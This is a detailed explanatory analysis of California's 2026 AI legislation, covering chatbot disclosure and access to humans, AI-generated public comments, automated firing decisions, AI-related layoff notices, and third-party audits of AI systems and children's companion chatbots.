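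The definition of services is a bigger problem. It covers only paid services, and it excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" with the chance to pay later. On a literal reading, a music service with a free tier falls outside the law even when a paying subscriber asks for help. A company that sells nothing else might not have to disclose its chatbot. The words "parts of services" suggest that lawmakers meant to exclude only the free tier, which would be the more sensible reading.

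Several industries also won exemptions. Credit bureaus are exempt, as are telephone and water companies for services that comply with the Public Utilities Commission's customer service rules. Hospitals are exempt for nearly everything they discuss with patients, including appointments and bills.

### What unions and businesses argued about the chatbot bill

The Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include call-center workers, sponsored AB 1609, according to the California Legislature's Assembly analysis. In May, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) argued that automated systems handle routine requests efficiently but struggle with problems that require judgment or empathy. He added that delays in reaching a person can keep people from getting medicines, health care and utility service.

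Business groups said little against the disclosure itself but objected to the requirement to offer customers a human. In an April letter, a coalition led by CalChamber (2026) complained that the bill covered free services and didn't make clear whose time zone set the required hours of 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The coalition also asked what would happen to a Californian studying in New York. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the time limits too rigid. They were then five minutes to reach a person and ten minutes on hold in total.

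Lawmakers met most of these objections. They tripled the first limit, raised the second to an hour, tied the duty to a company's own business hours, used account addresses to decide who is a Californian, and exempted free services. The business groups still opposed the bill in June, after the 15-minute limit was in place. In a letter also led by CalChamber (2026), they predicted significant operating costs, higher prices and possibly worse service. The prediction about costs was more convincing before lawmakers added the appointment option, which lets a company spread calls over the next day instead of hiring for the busiest hour. AB 1609 remained the most contested of the three bills, and the Assembly approved the final version 58 to 18.

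The bill combines two protections: disclosure that the customer is dealing with AI, and a way to reach somebody who can help when the AI can't. For most customers, the disclosure is less valuable. The woman in Stockton may not care much whether Megan is human as long as Megan can send a table leg. If Megan can't, she will care, and she will mainly need a way to reach somebody who can send it.

### What patients must be told

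The hospital exemption matters because California's existing law on medical AI is narrower than the exemption. AB 3030, a 2024 law, requires that messages about a patient's clinical information that health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices generate with AI include a disclaimer saying so and explain how to reach a human (California Legislature, *Health care services*, 2024). A chatbot that explains a blood test therefore has to disclose that it is AI. A hospital chatbot that argues with a patient about a medical bill seems to need no notice under AB 3030 or AB 1609, unless the 2018 law applies because the chatbot is deceiving the patient to sell something.

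SB 903, one of the two health care bills that Newsom vetoed, would have added a patient notice. GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) shows that therapists and companies offering psychotherapy would have had to tell patients before using AI to record or transcribe sessions, and explain why they were using it. They would also have needed the patient's explicit consent, which the patient could later withdraw. Accepting general terms of use would not have counted as consent. The same rule would have applied to the screening conversations that determine how urgently someone needs therapy. AB 3030 does not require this notice, because it covers AI that writes or talks to patients, not AI that records or transcribes what they say. The notice was a small part of a bill that mainly limited what AI could do in therapy. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 1 and 40 to 0 in favor of the bill.

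AB 2575, the other vetoed bill, did not require notice to patients in its final form, according to the enrolled text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026). An April version required a written notice about clinical decision software, which predicts or recommends diagnoses and treatments. But the notice went to the health workers who used the software, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Lawmakers removed this requirement before the final vote.

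### Who counts as a member of the public (SB 1159)

Senator Cabaldon's SB 1159 changes who has rights under seven open-government laws, which cover public records, legislative records, local and state meetings, state rulemaking and hearings, environmental review, and coastal development. In these laws, words such as "person" and "member of the public" no longer include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. Companies and associations still count as persons wherever these laws already treated them that way. The bill does not require anyone to label AI-written comments.

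The bill also prohibits knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person appeared before a government agency, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it. This impersonation ban covers both invented residents and real ones whose names someone used without permission. It does not cover a campaign that sends fake letters with ordinary mail-merge software, because it applies only to AI.

People may still use AI to take part themselves. A resident of Davis can have a chatbot write an entire letter about a bike lane, sign it and send it to the city council without mentioning the chatbot. But the "volume and frequency" of what people send must be reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a human being, and the bill gives no number. Five hundred records requests in one night would fail the test, but a reporter who used AI to send the same request to every city in the state would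 have a good argument that each city received only one.

This permission mentions only natural persons. A neighborhood association or an environmental group is also a "person" under most of these laws, but the bill neither expressly allows it to draft comments with AI nor forbids it from doing so. A court would be unlikely to throw out an association's comments on that ground, since a human presumably approved them, but a hostile agency could use the omission as an excuse to do so.

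### The comment campaigns that prompted the bill

Senator Christopher Cabaldon based his case for SB 1159 mainly on recent news reports. In a Senate floor analysis from the California Legislature (2026), he cites a Los Angeles Times report of at least 20,000 public comments generated by AI. In a press release, he refers to public relations firms that used software to send thousands of emails at a time, some in the names of real residents. He also claims that these campaigns swayed important votes, which is harder to establish than the number of emails. The bill's findings add an example from the United Kingdom, where AI services generate objections to building plans.

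Small governments are most at risk from floods of AI-generated comments. According to CalMatters' transcript of a hearing, Senator Cabaldon described a hypothetical city of fewer than 10,000 people that gets 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a vote. But KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) reported that he also told a committee in March that small local governments were already being overwhelmed.

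Local governments, the League of California Cities, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council backed the bill. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment firm, wrote that it would preserve the public's ability to take part in open government. In April, Oakland Privacy was the only organization on record against it. No lawmaker in either house voted against the final version, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026).

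### How an agency could tell a person from a machine

SB 1159 lets agencies use disclosure verification tools, but these will help very little because developers don't have to mark AI-generated text. An agency could check a recorded voice message or a photograph of a pothole, but most public comments are written. Software that guesses whether AI wrote a passage would not solve the problem either, because residents are allowed to use AI to write their comments.

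An agency does better to ask whether a real person meant to send the comment. A clerk can look for bursts of messages, repeated phrasing or addresses that don't exist, then write to a sample of the supposed senders to check. If 40 out of 50 reply that they never heard of the proposal, the council has good reason to discount the whole batch. A small city may not have time for this in the two days before a vote, and people who don't reply may still be real. The city also can't require this check before hearing someone in person, because California's law on local meetings lets people attend without giving their names.

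Suppose instead that all 50 say they clicked a button on an advocacy group's website and had its software write their letters. Each person has sent one comment, which is ordinary participation, and nobody has impersonated anyone. SB 1159 appears to allow this even if the group does it for 20,000 people. The city would still have 20,000 comments to read, so the bill does more to limit fraud than to limit the number of comments.

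Agencies could also be too quick to use the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) acknowledges that AI has made it easier for people to draft comments and take part in government. Those whom AI helps most may include people who write poorly in English or have a disability, and their letters may well read as if a machine wrote them. SB 1159 does not tell an agency what to do with a suspicious comment, and it gives the sender no notice or chance to object if the agency ignores it. An agency that receives an inconvenient records request in polished prose should have to ask who sent it before treating it as the work of a bot, but the bill does not expressly require this.

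## Telling workers about automated decisions and AI-related layoffs

SB 947 requires employers to tell a worker when they relied primarily on software to discipline or fire that worker. SB 951 requires them to disclose when AI is a main cause of a mass layoff.

### How much an employer may rely on software

SB 947 applies from July 1, 2027. The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, defines an automated decision system as a process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. The definition covers only output that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people, and it excludes spam filters, calculators and databases.

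The law covers private employers of every size as well as cities, school districts and state agencies. It requires disclosure only for discipline and dismissal, so an employer can use software to reject job applicants without giving notice under SB 947. When an employer disciplines or fires a worker, its duties depend on how heavily it relied on the software.

| Reliance on the software | Lawful? | What the employer must do |
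|---|---|---|
| Solely | No | Not applicable |
| Primarily | Yes, if a human corroborates the output | Give the worker a notice and, on request, a description of the data |
| Less than primarily | Yes | Nothing |

To corroborate the output, a reviewer can use performance evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. The reviewer can also go back to the data that the software used, but this is a weaker check because an error in the data would distort both the output and the review. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it in the decision. The employer can still fire the worker on other grounds.

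The law doesn't define "solely" or "primarily", and it sets no minimum for the review. A manager who approves 40 dismissals in ten minutes has arguably relied solely on the software, though the employer would say the manager reviewed every one. The line between primary and lesser reliance is likely to cause more trouble, because an employer that relied on the software to a lesser degree doesn't have to tell the worker anything. An employer that combines a score with a supervisor's opinion can plausibly say the score was only one factor.

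Lawmakers partly addressed this by shifting the burden of proof. In a case about sole reliance or missing corroboration, someone must first show that the employer used an automated system to make the decision. The employer must then prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives employers a good reason to keep records of how they made their decisions. The shift helps workers less if they never received a notice and don't know that the employer used a system.

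The clause also has a drafting error. It refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", wording left over from drafts that covered gig workers, whose accounts companies "deactivate". An employer could make a weak argument that the burden doesn't shift when it fires an ordinary employee, but the same sentence also mentions termination decisions.

### One dismissal, from score to data request

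Suppose a bakery in Modesto has cameras in its delivery vans. The camera software gives each driver a safety score out of 100 and recommends firing anyone who scores below 50. On Monday, July 12, 2027, a driver named Ray scores 44, mainly because the software counted 14 times when he held a phone while driving.

If Ray's manager fires him on the score alone, the bakery breaks the law. Suppose she instead watches six of the 14 clips and sees a phone in all of them. She has corroborated the score with the software's own data, which SB 947 allows. If the clips showed a sandwich in his hand, she could not use the score.

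She fires Ray on Thursday and must give him the written notice when she tells him. It has to be a separate document in plain language, in whatever language the bakery normally uses with its staff, and she can send it by email. It must contain four pieces of information:

- The bakery relied primarily on an automated decision system to fire him.
- A human reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output.
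- A named contact can tell him more about the decision and about his right to a description of his data.
- The bakery may not retaliate against him for using his rights.

The notice doesn't have to give Ray's score, name the software or explain the decision. To learn more, he can write to the contact and ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about him that the system used. The bakery must provide one and anonymize any information about other people, such as a customer in a clip.

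The law sets no deadline for the reply and doesn't define what makes a description meaningful. Ray would learn almost nothing from "video, speed and braking data", but a list of the 14 incidents with dates and times might show him that three happened on a day when a colleague drove the van. The list seems closer to what lawmakers wanted, but the bakery could defend a shorter description, and it doesn't have to give him the clips. The earlier draft entitled workers to a copy of their data, which would probably have let him see the clips.

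A court would almost certainly find that Ray has the right to ask, since the law requires the notice to tell fired workers about that right. Read literally, though, the law may exclude him, because it gives the right to an "employee", defined as a person employed by an employer, and the bakery has just fired him. If Ray finds a mistake, SB 947 gives him no appeal within the company, but he can complain to the Labor Commissioner.

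Unions can waive SB 947 in a collective agreement if the agreement itself protects workers from algorithmic management. Employers that give the bill's notice can skip substantially similar notices under other state laws, except those required by the state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. According to the California Employers Association's *Will California's WARN Act Catch Up With AI?* (2026), the state's privacy regulations cover employers with more than $25 million in annual revenue, among others, and some of the regulations take effect on January 1, 2027. A large employer may therefore have to follow two sets of rules for the same dismissal.

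### The layoff-notice law that SB 951 amends

California's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Act, usually called Cal/WARN, requires employers to give 60 days' written notice before they cut many jobs at once. It applies to industrial and commercial facilities that have, or had in the past 12 months, at least 75 workers. Three events require a notice:

- a mass layoff, meaning 50 or more employees within 30 days
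- a relocation of all or nearly all of the facility's operations to a place at least 100 miles away
- a "termination", which here means shutting down all or most of the facility's operations, not firing an individual

Only people who worked for the employer for at least six of the previous 12 months count as employees. The law leaves out seasonal workers, as well as film, broadcasting and construction crews hired for a single project. It also excuses employers when a physical calamity or an act of war forces the cuts.

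Employers send the notice to the affected employees, the state's Employment Development Department, the chief elected official of each city and county involved, and the local workforce development board, which helps people find new jobs. Since January 2026, employers have also had to specify whether they will arrange services for laid-off workers through the board, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026).

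SB 951 does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day period or the penalties, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) by the employment law firm Littler. The gaps in the older law remain. A company can replace 49 bookkeepers at one office with software, or 30 in January and 30 more in March, without notifying anyone. Leaving jobs unfilled after workers quit also requires no notice, because it isn't a layoff.

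### What SB 951 adds to the notice

Under the text CalMatters reproduces, the new duty applies when AI or other technology that replaces or automates jobs causes the layoff, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part". The notice must then state at the top, "This notice is for a technology displacement". It must also give the number of layoffs substantially due to automation, the occupations and work locations involved, the job functions the technology will take over, and the category or type of technology.

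Suppose an insurer in Sacramento plans to lay off 80 people on May 3, 2027, including 60 claims processors whose work an AI system will do. By March 4, the insurer must send a notice that lists the 60 processors and their office, describes functions such as checking claim forms against policies, and identifies the technology as, say, document-processing AI. The insurer doesn't have to name the product or its vendor.

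SB 951 takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Newsweek article *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives the date as July 2027, but that is when SB 947 starts. An employer planning layoffs for March 1 must give notice by December 31, the day before SB 951 takes effect, so the new details will mostly appear in notices about layoffs from March onward.

The Employment Development Department must publish a summary of these notices on its website, along with a quarterly statewide summary of the displacements employers report. SB 951 doesn't specify whether the summaries must name the employers.

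By January 1, 2028, the department must also report to the Legislature on how AI affects hiring. Lawmakers added this report after dropping the proposal to make employers notify the state when they stopped hiring because of AI. The law lists four possible topics. One is whether to bring that proposal back, and another is a summary of existing research. The department needs to cover only one of the four, so a literature review would be enough.

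### Deciding that AI caused a layoff

The insurer's case is easy because the AI system will do the work of the people who are leaving. It becomes harder if the insurer has also lost a large customer and would have cut 30 of the 60 processors anyway. Half of the cuts would probably count as a "substantial part", but the law doesn't define the phrase. The insurer could argue that the lost customer caused the layoff and that AI only removed the need to rehire anyone later.

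The duty doesn't apply if the insurer instead lays off 80 people to save money for AI computing, because the technology isn't replacing their jobs. Executives might also cut staff because they expect AI to do the work next year, before they have chosen a system. The law refers to functions that "will be automated," which suggests that these layoffs are covered, but it would be difficult for the employer to name the type of system before choosing one.

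The employer makes all these judgments, and SB 951 doesn't require the state to check them. Employers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role. A chief executive whose sales are falling may tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient, but blame restructuring in a notice to staff, the mayor and the state, because that explanation requires no further details. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified this potential reluctance as an obstacle when New York announced the first state policy of this kind.

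### What New York's checkbox has produced

Since March 2025, New York's layoff-notice form has asked employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the cuts. Employers that tick the box must name the technology. New York's law can reach smaller layoffs than California's. It covers cuts of 25 full-time employees if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce, and it generally requires 90 days' notice (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

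In almost a year, no employer ticked the box for automation. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had discussed adopting AI tools, but none selected automation as a reason for layoffs, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). The National Law Review found the same just over a year after the change. Giella's December 2026 article also reports no notices citing AI, but it refers to "the year since" the change, so it may not cover the rest of 2026.

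Employers are much more willing to mention AI elsewhere. Giella cites figures from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, which attribute 142,393 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure is 21 percent of all cuts in that period. These figures don't necessarily contradict New York's, since they aren't limited to one state or to layoffs that require notice, and most of the 2026 cuts probably came after the New York counts. They may also include cuts that companies blamed on AI because it made them look better than the real reason would.

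Still, a count of zero is hard to believe. If automation had contributed to layoffs at just one in 50 of New York's 162 employers, about three would have ticked the box. Giella suggests that either AI isn't driving layoffs or employers aren't reporting the reasons accurately. Inaccurate reporting is probably at least part of the explanation, because the form asks only whether automation contributed. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Gutstein and Uddin, however, describe the box as mandatory.

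California's version has some advantages, since the duty is in a statute and the notice must identify occupations and job functions. But "substantial part" is a stricter test than "contributed", and employers that admit to automation must write more than those that don't. The first quarterly summaries may well be nearly empty, and readers won't be able to tell whether AI has displaced few workers or employers haven't reported it. Connecticut's law on AI in layoff notices may offer another comparison, but it took effect in October 2026, too recently to have produced much evidence.

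New York's Legislature has since passed a bill that would collect broader information. The AI Labor Information Act would require publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on workers displaced by AI, jobs left unfilled because of it and new jobs created. In late August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The reports would include jobs that disappear when people quit, but they would still depend on employers' judgment about the cause. California already has a dashboard on AI and employment that uses unemployment insurance data, as the California Employers Association notes. That data doesn't depend on what employers admit, but it shows which industries are losing jobs better than it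 shows why.

### The unions' case and the employers' objections

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both bills, SB 947 jointly with the Teamsters. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, presented them as a way to "ensure human control over this technology". Her argument is fairly good for SB 947, because a person can catch software errors, such as mistaking a sandwich for a phone, and a worker who knows about the software has something specific to challenge. But a reviewer who only glances at the same data provides little human control, and the worker finds out about the software only after the employer has decided.

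Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, who wrote SB 951, argued that workers deserve to know when AI could affect their jobs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that employers were increasingly citing AI as a reason for cuts, but existing law didn't require them to say so in layoff notices. The information changes little for a laid-off claims processor, who gets no extra time or money. It is more useful to the local workforce board, which can avoid retraining the processor for another job that the same software will soon do.

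Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that CalChamber opposed both bills because of compliance costs and potential penalties. CalChamber also objected that SB 947's definitions were too broad or its standards undefined. The definition of an automated decision system is certainly broad, since "data analytics" could include a spreadsheet that ranks salespeople by revenue. That matters less than it seems, because the notice and review duties apply only when an employer relies primarily on the ranking to discipline or fire someone. An employer that does so can reasonably be expected to have someone find out why the worker ranked low.

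The complaint about undefined standards is stronger, because an employer must guess what "primarily" means and may later have to prove it guessed correctly. An unsure employer could, at little cost, have a person check the output and send the notice anyway. But the notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software, and a company that doesn't believe this will hesitate to put it in writing.

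The phrase "substantial part" in SB 951 raises a similar problem. California courts already decide whether discrimination was a "substantial motivating factor" in a firing, but they hear evidence from both sides, whereas an employer filling in a layoff notice decides alone. Official guidance with worked examples would make the decision easier and a false answer harder to excuse, but SB 951 doesn't require the state to write any.

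## Outside audits of AI systems and of chatbots used by children

For most of the disclosures California now requires, the state relies on the company's own account. An insurer decides for itself whether AI caused a layoff, and under SB 53 the largest developers describe their own safety precautions. In an audit, an outsider checks whether such statements are true. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its July 2026 analysis of SB 813 by quoting a claim that audits help people make informed choices. Audits can do that only if people learn what the auditors found, and they will learn very little of it under the three audit laws of 2026.

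SB 813 lets the state recognize organizations that assess the risks of AI, and AB 1405 regulates the businesses that audit AI. Neither bill requires a company to undergo an audit, so the CBS News headline about them, which refers to laws "requiring independent audits", is misleading. SB 1119 does require some operators of companion chatbots to undergo a child safety audit.

### Independent verification organizations (SB 813)

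An independent verification organization is an AI auditor that the state has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and models. Under the final text, which CalMatters reproduces, California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for applying, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or removing an organization.

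An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, for example to test whether AI models can help people break into computer networks. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay it at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. When deciding whether to remove an organization later, the agency must consider problems such as misstatements in audit reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

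The laboratory might not be eligible to register under a strict reading of SB 813, which defines an AI auditor as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Testing a model's hacking ability doesn't obviously fit that definition. But another clause says an organization can register without auditing compliance with state law. Lawmakers evidently wanted to admit such laboratories, and the agency will probably read the law that way.

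SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire one of these organizations, and the law sets no minimum safety level for models. Each organization proposes its own benchmarks, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

The agency will publish its criteria, along with a prominent statement that the state isn't endorsing any AI system. Each organization must also report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on funding changes that bear on its independence. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The report doesn't have to include findings about a particular model, and SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish an assessment or show it to the state, so a developer can publicize only its good results.

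Early drafts of SB 813 gave developers a much stronger reason to take part. The bill first made certification an affirmative defense, so a developer could defeat an injury lawsuit by proving that its model was certified at the time of the injury. Lawmakers later proposed a presumption of reasonable care, which they also dropped. Under the final text, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The developer can tell the jury about the audit, but the injured person can argue that the auditor missed the problem.

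A court would probably have admitted that evidence anyway, so the clause adds little. It is also unclear which audits qualify. An earlier draft directed the state to develop standards for assessing AI systems, but the final text mainly directs the agency to consider existing standards when it chooses organizations.

### The public registry of AI auditors (AB 1405)

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main requirement starts on January 1, 2029, when anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered with the Government Operations Agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

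A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has set up for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. A firm that checks a chatbot operator's child safety measures under SB 1119 will have to register, but a university team that chats with the same chatbot and publishes a study won't, because it isn't examining internal controls.

Read literally, the ban also covers employees who check their own company's controls, because it applies to any "person" who conducts such an audit. Those employees could hardly meet the law's independence rules. But a court would be very unlikely to read the ban as outlawing internal compliance reviews, because the law defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party.

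Because the audits focus on controls, an auditor can confirm that a company has a testing procedure and follows it without finding out whether the product is safe. An earlier version of SB 813 defined a covered audit as one that assesses whether a system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Both final laws refer to controls instead, which makes an audit easier to perform but less informative.

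The public registry will show the following for each auditor:

- its registration number, name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- its certifications
- a description of its services, in up to 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claims about accuracy, with trade secrets redacted

The law doesn't require the registry to list an auditor's clients, findings or complaints, so a parent who looks up an auditor may have no way of knowing about complaints against it. The agency must keep misconduct reports until 10 years after the auditor's registration ends, and share them with other state agencies where enforcement requires it. Auditors must also display their registration numbers in advertisements, where readers could easily mistake a number for official approval. The law requires the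 state's disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement to appear on the agency's website, but not in the advertisements.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the company it examined a report with the results and the evidence for them, suggested remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and a description of anything the auditor could not assess, including gaps in access. The description of gaps may be the most useful part, because a clean result means little if the company withheld many of its records. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

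The independence rules bar an auditor from having a business or financial interest that would probably impair its objectivity, though a reasonable fee alone doesn't count. An auditor may not review its own work, so a consultancy that designed a chatbot's crisis protocol can't audit that protocol. It also may not assign anyone who was employed by the client in the previous 12 months and had a significant role in the subject of the audit during that time. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.

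Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Without that rule, auditors can apply to a client as soon as the audit ends, which gives those who plan to do so a reason to be lenient.

Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an audit firm may not stop its employees from doing so or retaliate against them. The agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Removal would be a severe punishment for a firm that depends on covered audits for its income. The agency can also refer the case to the Attorney General.

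Licensed accountants must register too, but they can follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence. If the agency finds that an accountant has violated AB 1405, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Accounting firms have long experience of auditing controls, but it is less clear whether they can judge a chatbot's self-harm filter.

### Risk assessments and audits of companion chatbots (SB 1119)

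The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026) says companion chatbots "simulate human connection". Under Senator Steve Padilla's bill, operators that allow users under 18 must assess the risks to children, and those that are large enough must also have an outsider audit their safeguards. An operator that keeps children out avoids both duties but must publish how it determines users' ages.

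An operator can also choose not to determine ages and give every user the protections meant for children. It isn't clear whether such an operator needs an audit, because the audit rules apply to operators that allow children "once age has been determined". A court might well require one anyway, since the operator would plainly have children among its users.

Take an invented company with $3 billion in annual revenue that launches a chatbot called Wren on September 1, 2027, and lets teenagers use it. Before the launch, the company must document a risk assessment that covers four kinds of harm:

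- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The assessment must summarize the results of the company's evaluations and describe its methods, including the research, public benchmarks and child safety experts it consulted. If the company used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running its own tests. This requirement is sensible because a developer can tune a chatbot to do well on public tests. The company must then take and document reasonable measures against the risks it found.

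If Wren had launched in June 2027, it would not have needed an assessment until its first substantial modification. An earlier draft set a deadline of July 1, 2027 for existing chatbots as well, but lawmakers removed it. The exemption probably won't last long for most products, because companies update their chatbots often.

Wren needs its first audit by January 1, 2029. A chatbot launched after that date will need one before its release. The auditor is entitled to all documents reasonably necessary for the audit. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. SB 1119 doesn't expressly give the auditor access to the underlying model, but the auditor can open an account and talk to Wren as a teenager would.

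This paperwork reaches different readers, as the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets out.

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company | The auditor, as far as the audit requires |
| Child safety policy | The company | The public |
| Full audit report | The auditor | The company; the Attorney General on request, "for cause" |
| Summary of the audit | The company | The Attorney General, within 30 business days |
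| High-level summary of the audit | The company | The public, within 90 days |

If the auditor delivers the report on December 4, 2028, parents can expect the public summary by March 4, 2029. The weakest point in the arrangement is that the company writes the summary. The law requires the summary to describe the results of the assessment but doesn't specify how much detail it must contain. If the auditor found that Wren failed to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line in 12 of 50 tests, it might be enough for the company to write that "the auditor identified opportunities to strengthen crisis referrals."

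The summary a company gives the Attorney General must be fuller and describe the auditor's findings on any material departures from the law. A company officer must attest that it is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The Attorney General needs "cause" to request the full report. The law doesn't define the term, and any cause will often come mainly from the summary. A misleading summary therefore makes the state less likely to read the full report.

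The Attorney General can still use the confidential report to enforce the law. The confidentiality clause mentions reports but not summaries, so a journalist might be able to get the Attorney General's summary through a public-records request, though the Attorney General may have other grounds for refusing.

After the first audit, Wren needs another every two years. The company must also pay for an extra audit before any substantial modification that it judges, in its own risk assessment, to increase the risk to children.

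Until 2032, the audit requirement applies only to operators with at least $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that makes only companion chatbots may fall well below that threshold, even if many teenagers use its product. Operators below the threshold must still assess the risks and publish a safety policy, but neither has to be checked by an outside auditor before 2032.

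### A gap in the independence rules for chatbot audits

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section. The stricter one sets its own independence rules, makes auditors disclose conflicts of interest and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. It would have applied only if AB 1405 failed. Since AB 1405 takes effect on January 1, 2027, the other version applies, and it has none of these provisions. The digest at the top of the bill still mentions the perjury requirement, even though it does not apply.

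Lawmakers presumably expected AB 1405 to supply the missing rules, but its independence rules apply only to registered auditors. The state must start issuing registration numbers on January 1, 2029, which is also the deadline for the first chatbot audits. An operator that has its audit done in 2028, as Wren's does, may be able to hire an auditor not yet bound by those rules. SB 1119 still requires an "independent third-party auditor", but the version that applies doesn't define independence.

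The agency could reduce the problem by opening the registry before the January 1, 2029 deadline. The Legislature could also move the start date. Otherwise the first round of audits will take place under the weakest rules, and it will probably set expectations for later ones.

### What a chatbot may tell a child about itself

SB 1119 builds on SB 243, also by Padilla, which became law on October 13, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025). SB 243 required operators to tell users they knew to be minors that they were talking to AI (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026) and to repeat this disclosure every three hours (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

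| | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| When the children's rules apply | When the operator knows the user is a minor | Unless the operator has determined that the user is an adult |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Repeated every three hours | Repeated "periodically", in language suited to a child |
| Claims to be human | A notice if a reasonable person would be misled | Keeps that notice, and adds measures to prevent such claims to children |
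| Time limits | Reminders to take a break | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Risk assessment and audit | None | Both, with the audit limited to large operators until 2032 |

Under the new rule on claims, operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. The chatbot must also not simulate romantic interest in the child or claim to understand the child because of a special relationship. These provisions address the attachment a companion chatbot can create even when the child knows it is software, which a notice saying "I am an AI" does little to prevent.

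It will be hard to decide what counts as a chatbot claiming to be human or to have emotions. "I'm happy to help" is a claim to emotion if taken literally, and a chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson will talk as if it were human. The phrase "reasonable measures" allows for such cases, and for the occasional mistake, which doesn't necessarily break the law. For customer service chatbots, by contrast, AB 1609 bans all claims to be human.

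SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the replacement rules don't start until July 1, which leaves a six-month gap. During those months, operators must still give a notice to anyone who would reasonably mistake the chatbot for a human, and must still have a protocol on suicide and self-harm. The special reminders for children and the 2025 safeguard against sexually explicit material will lapse unless another statute covers them. This looks like an oversight, and few operators are likely to remove safeguards that they would have to rebuild by July.

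Children's advocates and groups that want to reform the technology industry supported SB 1119, while the California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups opposed it, according to a California Legislature analysis. The Senate approved the final version 39 to 0.

### Which state was first

The statutes don't support Newsom's claim that California was first, which MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) repeats. They also don't support WilmerHale's ranking of California third, after Connecticut and Virginia.

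Virginia has only ordered a study. The General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) told the commission to evaluate whether a framework for verification organizations would be feasible and to report by November 1, 2026.

Connecticut acted before California. On June 2, the Connecticut Governor's Office announced that Governor Lamont had signed SB 5, a broad technology law (*Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). The law includes a pilot program in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five verification organizations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Lawmakers also passed HB 5222, which replaces the pilot's provisions with substantially similar ones (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222*, 2026). BABL AI, an auditing firm, says the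 pilot starts on July 1, 2027 under SB 5.

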